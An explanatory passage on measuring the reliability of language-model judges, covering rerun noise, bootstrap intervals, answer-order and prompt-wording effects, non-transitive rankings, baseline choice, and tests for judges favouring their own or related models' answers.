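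Rerunning each judge on the same prompts helps separate noise from real differences between the judges. Suppose that, when rerun on 500 prompts, the old judge changes its winner on 20% and the new judge on 10%, an average of 15%. If the two judges disagree with each other on 30% of prompts, the excess disagreement is 15 points, so they do differ on individual prompts, even though the effect on the ranking is uncertain. If the old judge's 100 changes fall either way at random, about one rerun in twenty would move the win rate by 4 points or more, even with the same judge.

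For statistics more complicated than a win rate, evaluators can use a bootstrap. They draw 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keep every verdict for each drawn prompt, from both judges, both answer orders and all reruns. They recompute both rankings, repeat this several thousand times, and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences between the two rankings.

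The bootstrap has to draw whole prompts because verdicts on the same prompt are related. Judging each pair five times in both orders produces 5,000 verdicts per judge from only 500 prompts. Treating those verdicts as independent could make the interval about three times too narrow. If several prompts come from the same document or topic, the bootstrap should draw whole documents or topics.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the judge's noise. In Ayyagari's results for Gemini, between four and six of the nine pairs of adjacent models in each ranking were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the benchmarks contain a limited number of prompts. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge to measure its noise, but only more prompts can resolve most of these near-ties.

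### Answer order

Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 40 of 100 prompts. On the other 60 it judges the content, preferring A on 36 and B on 24. A then wins 76% of the comparisons if it always comes first, and 36% if B does. If an evaluation shows the answers in only one order, its ranking could therefore reverse when the new judge favours a different position, even if both judges assess content the same way.

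Judging both orders removes this effect. In the example, averaging the two gives A a win rate of 56%. Han and Kim's stricter rule, which requires a win in both orders, gives the same result because the 40 inconsistent prompts become ties. But those prompts then give no information about which model is better, and they pull the win rate from 60% towards 50%. The most information is lost when the judge is weak or the answers are close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared models three at a time. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, answer order changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of prompts.

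To test for position bias, evaluators can compute each judge's win rates separately for the two answer orders. If swapping the judge reverses the ranking of models A and B in only one order, position bias is a likely explanation.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested how judges respond when neither answer is better. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. When the two answers were identical, judges almost always declared a tie. In the main study, two judges did so on all 102 items, under both a neutral and a strict prompt.

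Results were very different for 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same number of checklist requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | One win, one tie | Two ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Judging each pair in both orders would cancel nearly all of Llama's false preferences, but not Qwen2.5-14B's preferences in the 27 pairs where it chose the same answer both times. A stable preference can become a judge-by-candidate interaction if one candidate model tends to write in the style the judge favours. Such a preference is not necessarily a mistake, since answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in quality. The test was small, with all 60 pairs drawn from only ten invented tasks.

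A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from picking winners among the equal pairs. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge chose the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called ties in the cases it missed. An evaluator who changes the judge and tightens the prompt at the same time can't tell which change produced the extra ties.

### Wording of the judging prompt

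In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much the wording of the instructions matters by itself. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as one asking whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asking whether it is "accurate". They also gave each judge the same instruction twice. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, they subtracted each judge's agreement with itself under identical wording from its agreement across the two wordings.

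| Task | Possible verdicts | Change in agreement | Clearly more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points | Yes |
| Checking a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points | Yes |
| Choosing the better response | A or B | −4.5 points | No |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points | No |

Judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, and the last column accounts for this. Treating all the judges as independent would have changed both "No" entries to "Yes".

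The loss was largest for ratings, largely because a five-point scale gives a judge more answers to switch between. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Pointwise scoring may therefore be more sensitive to wording than pairwise comparison, although most of the changed ratings moved by only one step. The study did not rank candidates, and rewording that raises or lowers every candidate's scores equally would not change the ranking. It also included no OpenAI judges, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing.

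A small effect of wording is reassuring only if the judge gives consistent answers to the same prompt. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of wording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because agreement was already low before the wording changed and had less room to drop.

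Larger changes to a prompt can change a score as much as a new judge does. One of Yorke's prompts, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and also dropped some other instructions, lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.1 points, moving it from slightly ahead of its opponent, o3-mini, to slightly behind. Replacing the judge, GPT-4.1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the original prompt lowered the score by 4.0 points. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the score by only half a point, though the share of outcomes that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns.

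Repeated runs do not average out the effect of prompt wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges evaluated ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts, and the majority winner changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. A sound comparison of judges therefore uses two or three prompts chosen in advance and gives all of them to both judges. If a ranking reversal appears under only one prompt, the evaluator should report it as a result for that combination of judge and prompt.

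The format of the judge's replies also needs checking. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the program that read the verdicts could not interpret about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. Changing the judge can shift a ranking simply because verdicts are missing for different prompts.

### Non-transitive verdicts and the choice of baseline

Ranking candidates by comparing each with one baseline assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Verdicts that break this rule are non-transitive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60% of prompts. With C as the baseline, B wins 60% of comparisons and A wins 40%, so B ranks first. With B as the baseline, A wins 60% and B, compared with itself, gets 50%, so A ranks first.

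Xu and colleagues tested whether judges' verdicts are transitive, using 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when it judged three models of clearly different quality, and on 8.5% when it judged three similar models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were non-transitive on more than 20% of prompts in both cases. Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity. Showing GPT-4 Turbo the answers in both orders, instead of one order at random, cut the non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, but some remained even where answer order made no difference.

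The overall win rates contained no full cycle, but smaller inconsistencies still changed the ranking. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o also won 68%, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72%. The choice of baseline therefore decided which of the two ranked higher. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Keeping the same rank is hard when scores are often a point or two apart, so some of the movement is probably noise.

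A judge's overall preferences can form a cycle even when its verdicts on each prompt are consistent. If it ranks the models A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. Models with different strengths can produce such a cycle under any judge.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, equivalent to reducing the number of reversed pairs from about 17 to 13 out of 190. The Bradley–Terry model still assigns each language model a single strength, so it averages over any cycles without explaining them. Comparing all pairs requires many comparisons when the list of models is long, so the researchers also describe a tournament that matches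 each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used over 850,000 comparisons with 22 baselines on Arena-Hard v2.0, and found that the choice of baseline affected reliability about as much as the choice of judge. Very strong or very weak baselines make candidates harder to tell apart. If two candidates' Bradley–Terry strengths differ by 0.2, their win rates are 50% and 55% against a baseline as strong as the weaker candidate, but 4.7% and 5.7% against a baseline three units stronger. The gap shrinks fivefold, while the random error only about halves.

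The paper advises against using a baseline to compare three or fewer models. Comparing two candidates directly removes any effect of the baseline. If a baseline is necessary, repeating the evaluation with the old judge and a different baseline shows whether changing the baseline alone can reorder the candidates.

### When a few comparisons decide the winner

Huang, Shen and colleagues (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025) developed a method that searches for the comparisons that most influence a ranking, removes them and refits the Bradley–Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 human votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models.

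| Data | Verdicts from | Removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets have an unusually large effect in a Bradley–Terry model, because the effect of each result on a language model's estimated strength depends on the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pushes its estimate up with a weight of 0.05, while a loss pushes it down with a weight of 0.95.

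These are worst-case removals, and dropping two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The finding means the top two models were nearly tied, so a new judge could easily have reversed them. Huang and colleagues found that neither human nor language model verdicts were consistently more fragile.

A confidence interval is still needed alongside their check. In the 500-prompt example, putting B ahead under the old judge would require removing 21 of A's 260 wins, or 4.2% of the data. By this measure, A's lead is far more robust than the lead on Chatbot Arena, but 500 prompts are too few to show that A is the better model.

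## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

Sometimes the judge is also one of the models being ranked. If it favours its own answers over equally good answers from other models, it has a self-preference, and it will probably rank lower when another model judges. Self-preference depends on the pairing of judge and candidate, so adding prompts does not average it out. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure.

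### Self-votes alone

The simplest measure is the self-vote rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. A rate of 80% could mean that the judge is biased, or that it wrote the better answer 80% of the time.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, but they were also more accurate as judges. Unbiased judges would show the same pattern, so the rate at which a judge chooses its own answers is not evidence of bias without an independent measure of which answers were better.

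### Comparison with human or gold labels

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compares judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. It measures bias as the rate at which a judge agreed with voters who preferred its own answer, minus the rate at which it agreed with voters who preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with voters in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other one (42.4%). Its bias was 0.52, the highest of the eight judges. Three of the others had negative values, meaning they underrated their own answers.

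Errors in the human votes can produce a large measured bias even for an unbiased judge. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 90% of prompts, and voters and the judge each identify the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Votes for the other answer are then wrong 69% of the time, so the judge is often right to disagree with them. It agrees with 78% of the votes for its own answers but only 38% of the votes against them, which gives a measured bias of 0.40. Voters preferred GPT-4's answers in 88% of the real comparisons, so this effect probably inflated its measured bias.

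Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared judges' scores with gold judgments, which are labels meant to reflect each answer's true quality. Their DBG score is the score a judge gives its own answers minus the gold score for the same answers. Subtracting the gold score removes the effect of quality on average, but only to the extent that the gold labels are accurate.

Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that language model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a rate 70% higher would be 68%. Authorship is only one possible reason for the gap. A judge may also prefer a style that it happens to write in, or be unable to detect its own mistakes.

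### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study of the cause of self-preference, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models more accurately than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned models and found that self-preference rose with the models' ability to recognise their own text. Controlled experiments ruled out some simple alternative explanations, and the researchers concluded that recognition contributes to the bias.

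Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity between two answers was the same, most judges were about as likely to pick an answer whether or not they had written it. This suggests that they favoured text because it was familiar, not because it was their own. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they did not test this explanation on it.

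A forum post about the recognition study describes a third possibility, that a judge checks an answer by in effect answering the question again and comparing the results. If it made a mistake the first time, it will probably make the same one again and approve its own wrong answer. It would do this even if it could not recognise its own writing, and it would also approve another model's answer that contained the same mistake.

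### Tasks with checkable answers

Evaluators don't have to rely on human votes or another model's opinion when a program can check the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues looked at prompts on which exactly one of the two answers, the judge's or its opponent's, was correct. The strongest judges were usually right when they chose their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when only its opponent was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

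Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how votes on right and wrong answers combine into a judge's overall bias. Let a be the judge's task accuracy, here the share of prompts on which its answer is better than its opponent's. Let r be its self-vote rate when its answer is better, and w its self-vote rate when its answer is worse. Then

self-vote rate = a·r + (1 − a)·w

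bias = self-vote rate − a = (1 − a)·w − a·(1 − r)

The term (1 − a)·w is unearned credit, which the judge gets by voting for its own answer when that answer is worse. The term a·(1 − r) is unrecognised merit, which arises when the judge's own answer is better but it doesn't vote for it.

Suppose a judge answers 60% of tasks correctly, and votes for its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong.

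| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-vote rate | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Unearned credit | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Unrecognised merit | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Bias | 0.16 − 0.06 | 0.10 |

A positive bias can come from guessing, so it does not prove that the judge favours its own answers. A judge that flips a coin votes for itself half the time, so its bias is 0.5 − a, where a is the share of prompts on which its answers are better. That bias is +0.30 if its answers are better on 20% of prompts and −0.30 if they are better on 80%. Real judges also have to guess on some questions, particularly those they got wrong themselves.

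### Pairs of equal quality

On open-ended tasks, evaluators can look for pairs of equally good answers, so that a difference in quality can't explain why a judge prefers its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this for 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, graded every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average grades were no more than 0.25 points apart.

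Yang and colleagues showed each judge its own answer next to an equally good one, in both orders, and recorded how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they used pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and recorded how often the judge chose it both times. They then subtracted this baseline from the rate at which the judge chose its own answer.

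| Judge | Chose own answer twice | Baseline | Self-preference | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Of the 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers, and 3 scored close to zero. A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B had almost no measured self-preference because it hardly ever chose the same answer in both orders. The last column of the table gives results from a separate check on 100 easy pairs, whose grades were at least 2.5 points apart, and Llama-3.2-3B did no better than chance on these.

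Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for a style, but it cannot. By their definition, each answer in a pair is the designated one in turn, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. This corrects for position bias, but a judge that likes long lists and also writes them will still get a positive score, even if it likes other models' long lists just as much.

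The other weakness is the definition of equal quality. GPT-5's and Gemini's grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point limit for an equal pair. Three human experts grouped answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs in a set chosen to be difficult. The labels are therefore not arbitrary, but a judge whose scoring preferences differ from those of GPT-5 and Gemini can appear biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score may mean only that the two graders score its style higher than it does.

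### Comparison with another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a test that separates self-preference from poor judgment. They take a prompt on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer and find another model whose answer is also worse. The judge compares each of these two answers with the reference. If it prefers its own answer to the reference more often than it prefers the other model's, the excess is evidence of self-preference. If it prefers both equally often, its errors on that prompt come from poor judgment.

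In the example above, the judge voted for its own wrong answers at a rate of 0.40. If it also votes for another model's wrong answers at a rate of 0.35, authorship accounts for the difference of 0.05. The judge is wrong on 40% of prompts, so authorship raises its overall self-vote rate by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The other 0.14 of its unearned credit comes from votes it would give to any model's wrong answers. Self-preference could therefore move the judge above only those candidates that lead it by less than about two percentage points, unless authorship also affects its votes when it is right.

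Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to the set-ups of four earlier studies. A few of their results appear below. The rate for other models' answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Judge | Task | Voted for own inferior answer | Voted for another model's | Excess (points) | Inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
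| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama-3.3-70B strongly favoured its own wrong answers on MMLU but not on MATH500, so a judge that passes the test on one task may fail it on another. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers on MMLU more than a third of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers just as often.

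When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was far more likely to choose an inferior summary if another model had written it than if GPT-4 had. This is surprising because Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference in the same set-up. However, the other summaries came from newer models such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better than GPT-4's. The test requires only that both summaries rank below the reference, in this case according to GPT-5.

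The same problem arises on checkable tasks if the two models make different mistakes, because a judge may find its own mistake more convincing. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test only on cases where the other model gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, an excess remained for Llama-3.3-70B (13 points), Qwen2.5-32B (12 points) and Qwen2.5-72B (8 points), so different wrong answers cannot fully explain the self-preference of these three models. For the other eight judges, the excess was close to zero or negative.

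### What the 89.6% figure measures

Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure of 89.6% in two ways. In the abstract, they seem to say that the results that remained statistically significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, which would leave only about a tenth for authorship.

Their detailed results support the second description. For each judge and task, we can divide the rate at which the judge votes for other models' inferior answers by the rate at which it votes for its own. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, this ratio is 42.7 / 62.0 = 69%. The ratio averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations of judge and task that do not involve news summaries, and 93.5% when the four that do are included.

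The figure is an average of ratios, not a share of a total, so a combination with 20 inferior answers counts as much as one with 2,341. Judges that preferred other models' inferior answers have ratios above 100%, which offset the lower ratios of judges with a clear self-preference. The underlying rates are easier to interpret. Across the same 50 combinations, judges voted for their own inferior answers about 39% of the time and for other models' about 34% of the time, an average excess of roughly 5 percentage points.

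That average combines very different results. Of all 54 combinations, 28 had a statistically significant excess, while 21 had none or a negative one. The study is good evidence that earlier work overstated self-preference, but it does not show that the bias is negligible for any particular judge.

### Whether stronger models are more biased

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to vote for their own answers when those answers were wrong. The trend was clear on MATH500 and MMLU and weaker on MBPP+. Some of these votes would have gone to any wrong answer, and subtracting them changes which judges look most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own wrong answers (25.8%) but the largest excess after that subtraction (10.3 percentage points).

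Some of the trend remains after the subtraction. In Roytburg and colleagues' MMLU results, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge.

| Parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (points) | 2.8 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 19.3 |

Llama judges, by contrast, had no excess on MATH500 at any size. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference on open-ended prompts. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were equally accurate on the easy pairs, but only V3.2 strongly favoured its own answers. Han and Kim found that the two larger Claude judges favoured Anthropic's models and the smaller one did not.

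Stronger models make fewer mistakes, even where they are more biased about them. The effect on a ranking depends on the error rate multiplied by the excess, so a larger excess does not by itself make a strong model the worse judge. For example, a weak model that is wrong on 50% of prompts and has an excess of 4 points gains 2 points in its overall self-vote rate. A strong model that is wrong on 10% of prompts and has an excess of 20 points gains the same amount.

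### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The rate was lowest for judges trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Those judges were different models from the ones that gave short reasoning or none, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

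Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with five judges on three tasks and concluded that the evidence for a benefit was limited. Their results are more favourable if one looks only at the excess over other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | Task | Voted for own wrong answer, without → with reasoning | Excess, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% → 68.2% | 23.3 → 9.7 |
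| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP+ | 45.0% → 27.0% | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MATH500 | 35.7% → 45.9% | −2.8 → 18.4 |

With reasoning, judges voted for their own wrong answers less often in only 7 of the 15 combinations of judge and task, but the excess fell in 11. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B became slightly more likely to vote for its own wrong answers but much more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers, so its self-preference shrank even though its judgment got worse. Most of the cases where the excess did not fall were on MATH500, where it rose for three of the five judges. The reported number of wrong answers differs between the runs with and without reasoning, so small changes mean little.

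On open-ended prompts, Yang and colleagues tried using reasoning to reduce bias in four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, but in some cases it slightly increased the bias. They had more success when they asked each judge to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, though most of the four judges still had a substantial bias.

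Reasoning therefore does not reliably stop a judge from favouring its own answers. An evaluator who plans to use a judge with reasoning should also test it with reasoning, because results may differ between prompts with and without it.

### Running the test

For tasks with checkable answers, the best available test compares the judge's own wrong answers with another model's. It uses prompts that the judge answered wrongly and that have a correct reference answer. Each prompt also needs a wrong answer from another developer's model, if possible one with the same mistake. The judge compares each wrong answer with the reference, in both orders and without the models' names, using the same judging prompt as the real evaluation. The result is the difference between how often the judge prefers its own wrong answers to the reference and how often it prefers the other wrong answers to the reference.

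The test requires many prompts that the judge itself answered wrongly. Suppose that replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's changes the verdict on a quarter of these prompts, and that the excess is 5 points. With 400 such prompts, the 95% interval is 5 ± 4.9 points, which barely excludes zero. If the judge is wrong on 40% of prompts, it takes 1,000 prompts to collect 400 mistakes, but if it is wrong on 5%, it takes 8,000. The real number is higher, because the reference must also be right on those prompts and another model must also be wrong. For the strongest judges, evaluators may have to choose especially difficult questions, and the result may then not apply to ordinary ones.

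A judge may also favour its own answers when both are correct, which this test does not detect. Evaluators can check for that with pairs of correct answers, comparing how often the judge picks its own with how often judges from other developers pick the same answers. If the judge picks its own answers in 58% of pairs and the other judges pick them in 55%, then 5 of the 8 points above an even split come from qualities that all the judges favour. The other 3 points could reflect the judge's different preferences rather than the fact that it wrote the answers, but they would affect the ranking either way. The same comparison works for open-ended tasks.

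An evaluator who only needs a fair ranking can avoid having to test for this bias by leaving the judge's model out of the candidates. That model can still serve as the fixed baseline, since a bias towards the baseline lowers every candidate's score, much as a severe judge would. With several judges, each can instead skip its own answers, but different sets of judges then score different candidates, so pointwise scores need a correction for judge severity. Neither method removes any bias a judge has towards related models, such as others from the same developer.

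## Testing whether a judge favours related models

Even if an evaluator leaves the judge out of a ranking, some of the candidates may be related to it. A judge and a candidate may belong to the same family or come from the same developer, as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku do. They may make similar mistakes, even if different companies built them. The candidate may also have been trained on answers or labels from the judge or one of its relatives.

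A judge and a model it scores can be related by having the same developer, sharing training data or making similar mistakes. These links overlap, because models in one family tend to share training data and make similar mistakes, but each link needs a separate test. Anyone can look up a model's developer, and an evaluator can measure how similar two models' mistakes are, but companies rarely disclose all their training data.

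### Comparing judges on the same candidate

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for family preference in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a judge and a set of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge scored its own answers. Every judge compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, which produced 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. They averaged the two orders, so a candidate that won once and lost once scored 0.5. A candidate's mean score with a judge, which they call support, works like a win rate.

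The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, while the other three judges gave them 0.421 on average. Both judges therefore rated their own family 0.076 higher than the other judges did. Comparing scores only within each judge's row would make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, because the Qwen judge gave the other three families an average of 0.460 and the Yi judge gave the families other than Yi 0.501.

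The additive model from the first section shows what goes wrong. Each comparison shares out exactly one point, so every judge's average is 0.5 and judge severity drops out. The support that judge j gives candidate c is then

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is the candidate's average standing and γ(j, c) is the judge-by-candidate interaction. The b terms sum to zero, and so do the interactions in each row and each column. For a family f, the other three cells in its judge's row therefore average 0.5 − (b(f) + γ(f, f))/3, which gives

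row difference = 4/3 × (b(f) + γ(f, f))

The row difference includes b(f), so a strong family's judge looks biased even if it has no family preference. Now keep the candidate fixed and compare judges. The other three judges' support for family f averages 0.5 + b(f) − γ(f, f)/3, so b(f) cancels:

column difference = 4/3 × γ(f, f)

Qwen and Yi both have an interaction of 0.057 with their own judges. Qwen's standing is 0.063 above average, which adds 0.084 to its row difference, while Yi's is 0.060 below average, which subtracts 0.080.

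| Candidate family | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Column difference | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 | +0.057 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 | +0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 | +0.056 |

All four column differences are positive and statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. The row differences have the same average because the quality terms sum to zero. The row comparison is therefore correct for the panel as a whole but wrong for individual judges.

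### What 6.7 points can do to a ranking

The measured gap is wider because the judges in the comparison group also have relatives among the candidates. Suppose every judge adds the same amount, e, to its relative's win rate in each match. A candidate gains e under its own family's judge. Under each other judge, it loses e in one of its three matches, the one against that judge's relative, so it loses e/3 on average. The column difference is e + e/3, so 6.7 points correspond to an e of about 5 points.

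On these assumptions, replacing a related judge with a neutral one would lower a candidate's win rate by about 5 points. In a direct match between two families, replacing one side's judge with the other's would change the win rate by about 10 points. A model that wins 54% of comparisons under a neutral judge would win 59% under its own family's judge and 49% under its rival's.

Awuni and colleagues compared the 6.7-point effect with the gaps between neighbouring models on AlpacaEval. In the top ten at the time, 8 of the 9 gaps were smaller, and the median gap was 1.09 points. This comparison shows only the scale of the effect, since AlpacaEval uses a different judge and a fixed baseline.

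The average lift was positive in all 72 combinations of prompt source, judge size and treatment of ties, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the main estimate to 3.7 points. Position bias hides some of the preference for related models. The winner changed with the answer order in 55.4% of pairs, and each of those pairs counts as 0.5 regardless of any such preference.

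The researchers also checked their result against human labels. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. The researchers then ran a regression on the 248 of these pairs that had usable verdicts from every judge. The same-family coefficient was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them, which the researchers take as evidence that quality does not explain the effect.

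However, controlling for human preference could not have removed the effect, because all four judges evaluated every pair. Each answer had one related judge and three unrelated ones, whether or not people liked it, so human preference was uncorrelated with relatedness by design. This crossed design protects the result from differences in answer quality. The human labels could still be used to test whether the extra votes went to answers that people also preferred, since a judge might simply be better at recognising the merits of answers from its own family.

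Familiarity may account for part of the preference, as it may for self-preference. The judges gave related answers a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for unrelated ones, so a typical token in a related answer was about twice as probable. When the researchers added this measure to a regression with other controls, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They warn against reading 61% as the share of the preference that familiarity causes. Something else about related text could make it both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge.

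### Separating family preference from self-preference

A judge's preference for its own answers can look like a preference for its whole family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate the two separately with a regression that has this form:

judge's score = constant for that judge + β × human score + γ [if the judge wrote the answer] + λ [if another model in its family wrote it] + error

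Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. Another term accounts for differences between the six qualities that people and judges rated, such as helpfulness and completeness. The data cover 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges.

GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between candidates. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the measured self-preference. Controlling for answer length barely changed the results.

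The method depends on the human scores, and agreement between raters was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement). As in tests for self-preference, errors in the human scores can make a family that writes better answers appear to receive a bonus. Replacing the human scores with ratings from a family of judges left out of the analysis gave similar results. This makes such errors a less likely explanation but does not rule them out, because judges may share preferences that people don't have.

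### Null and mixed results

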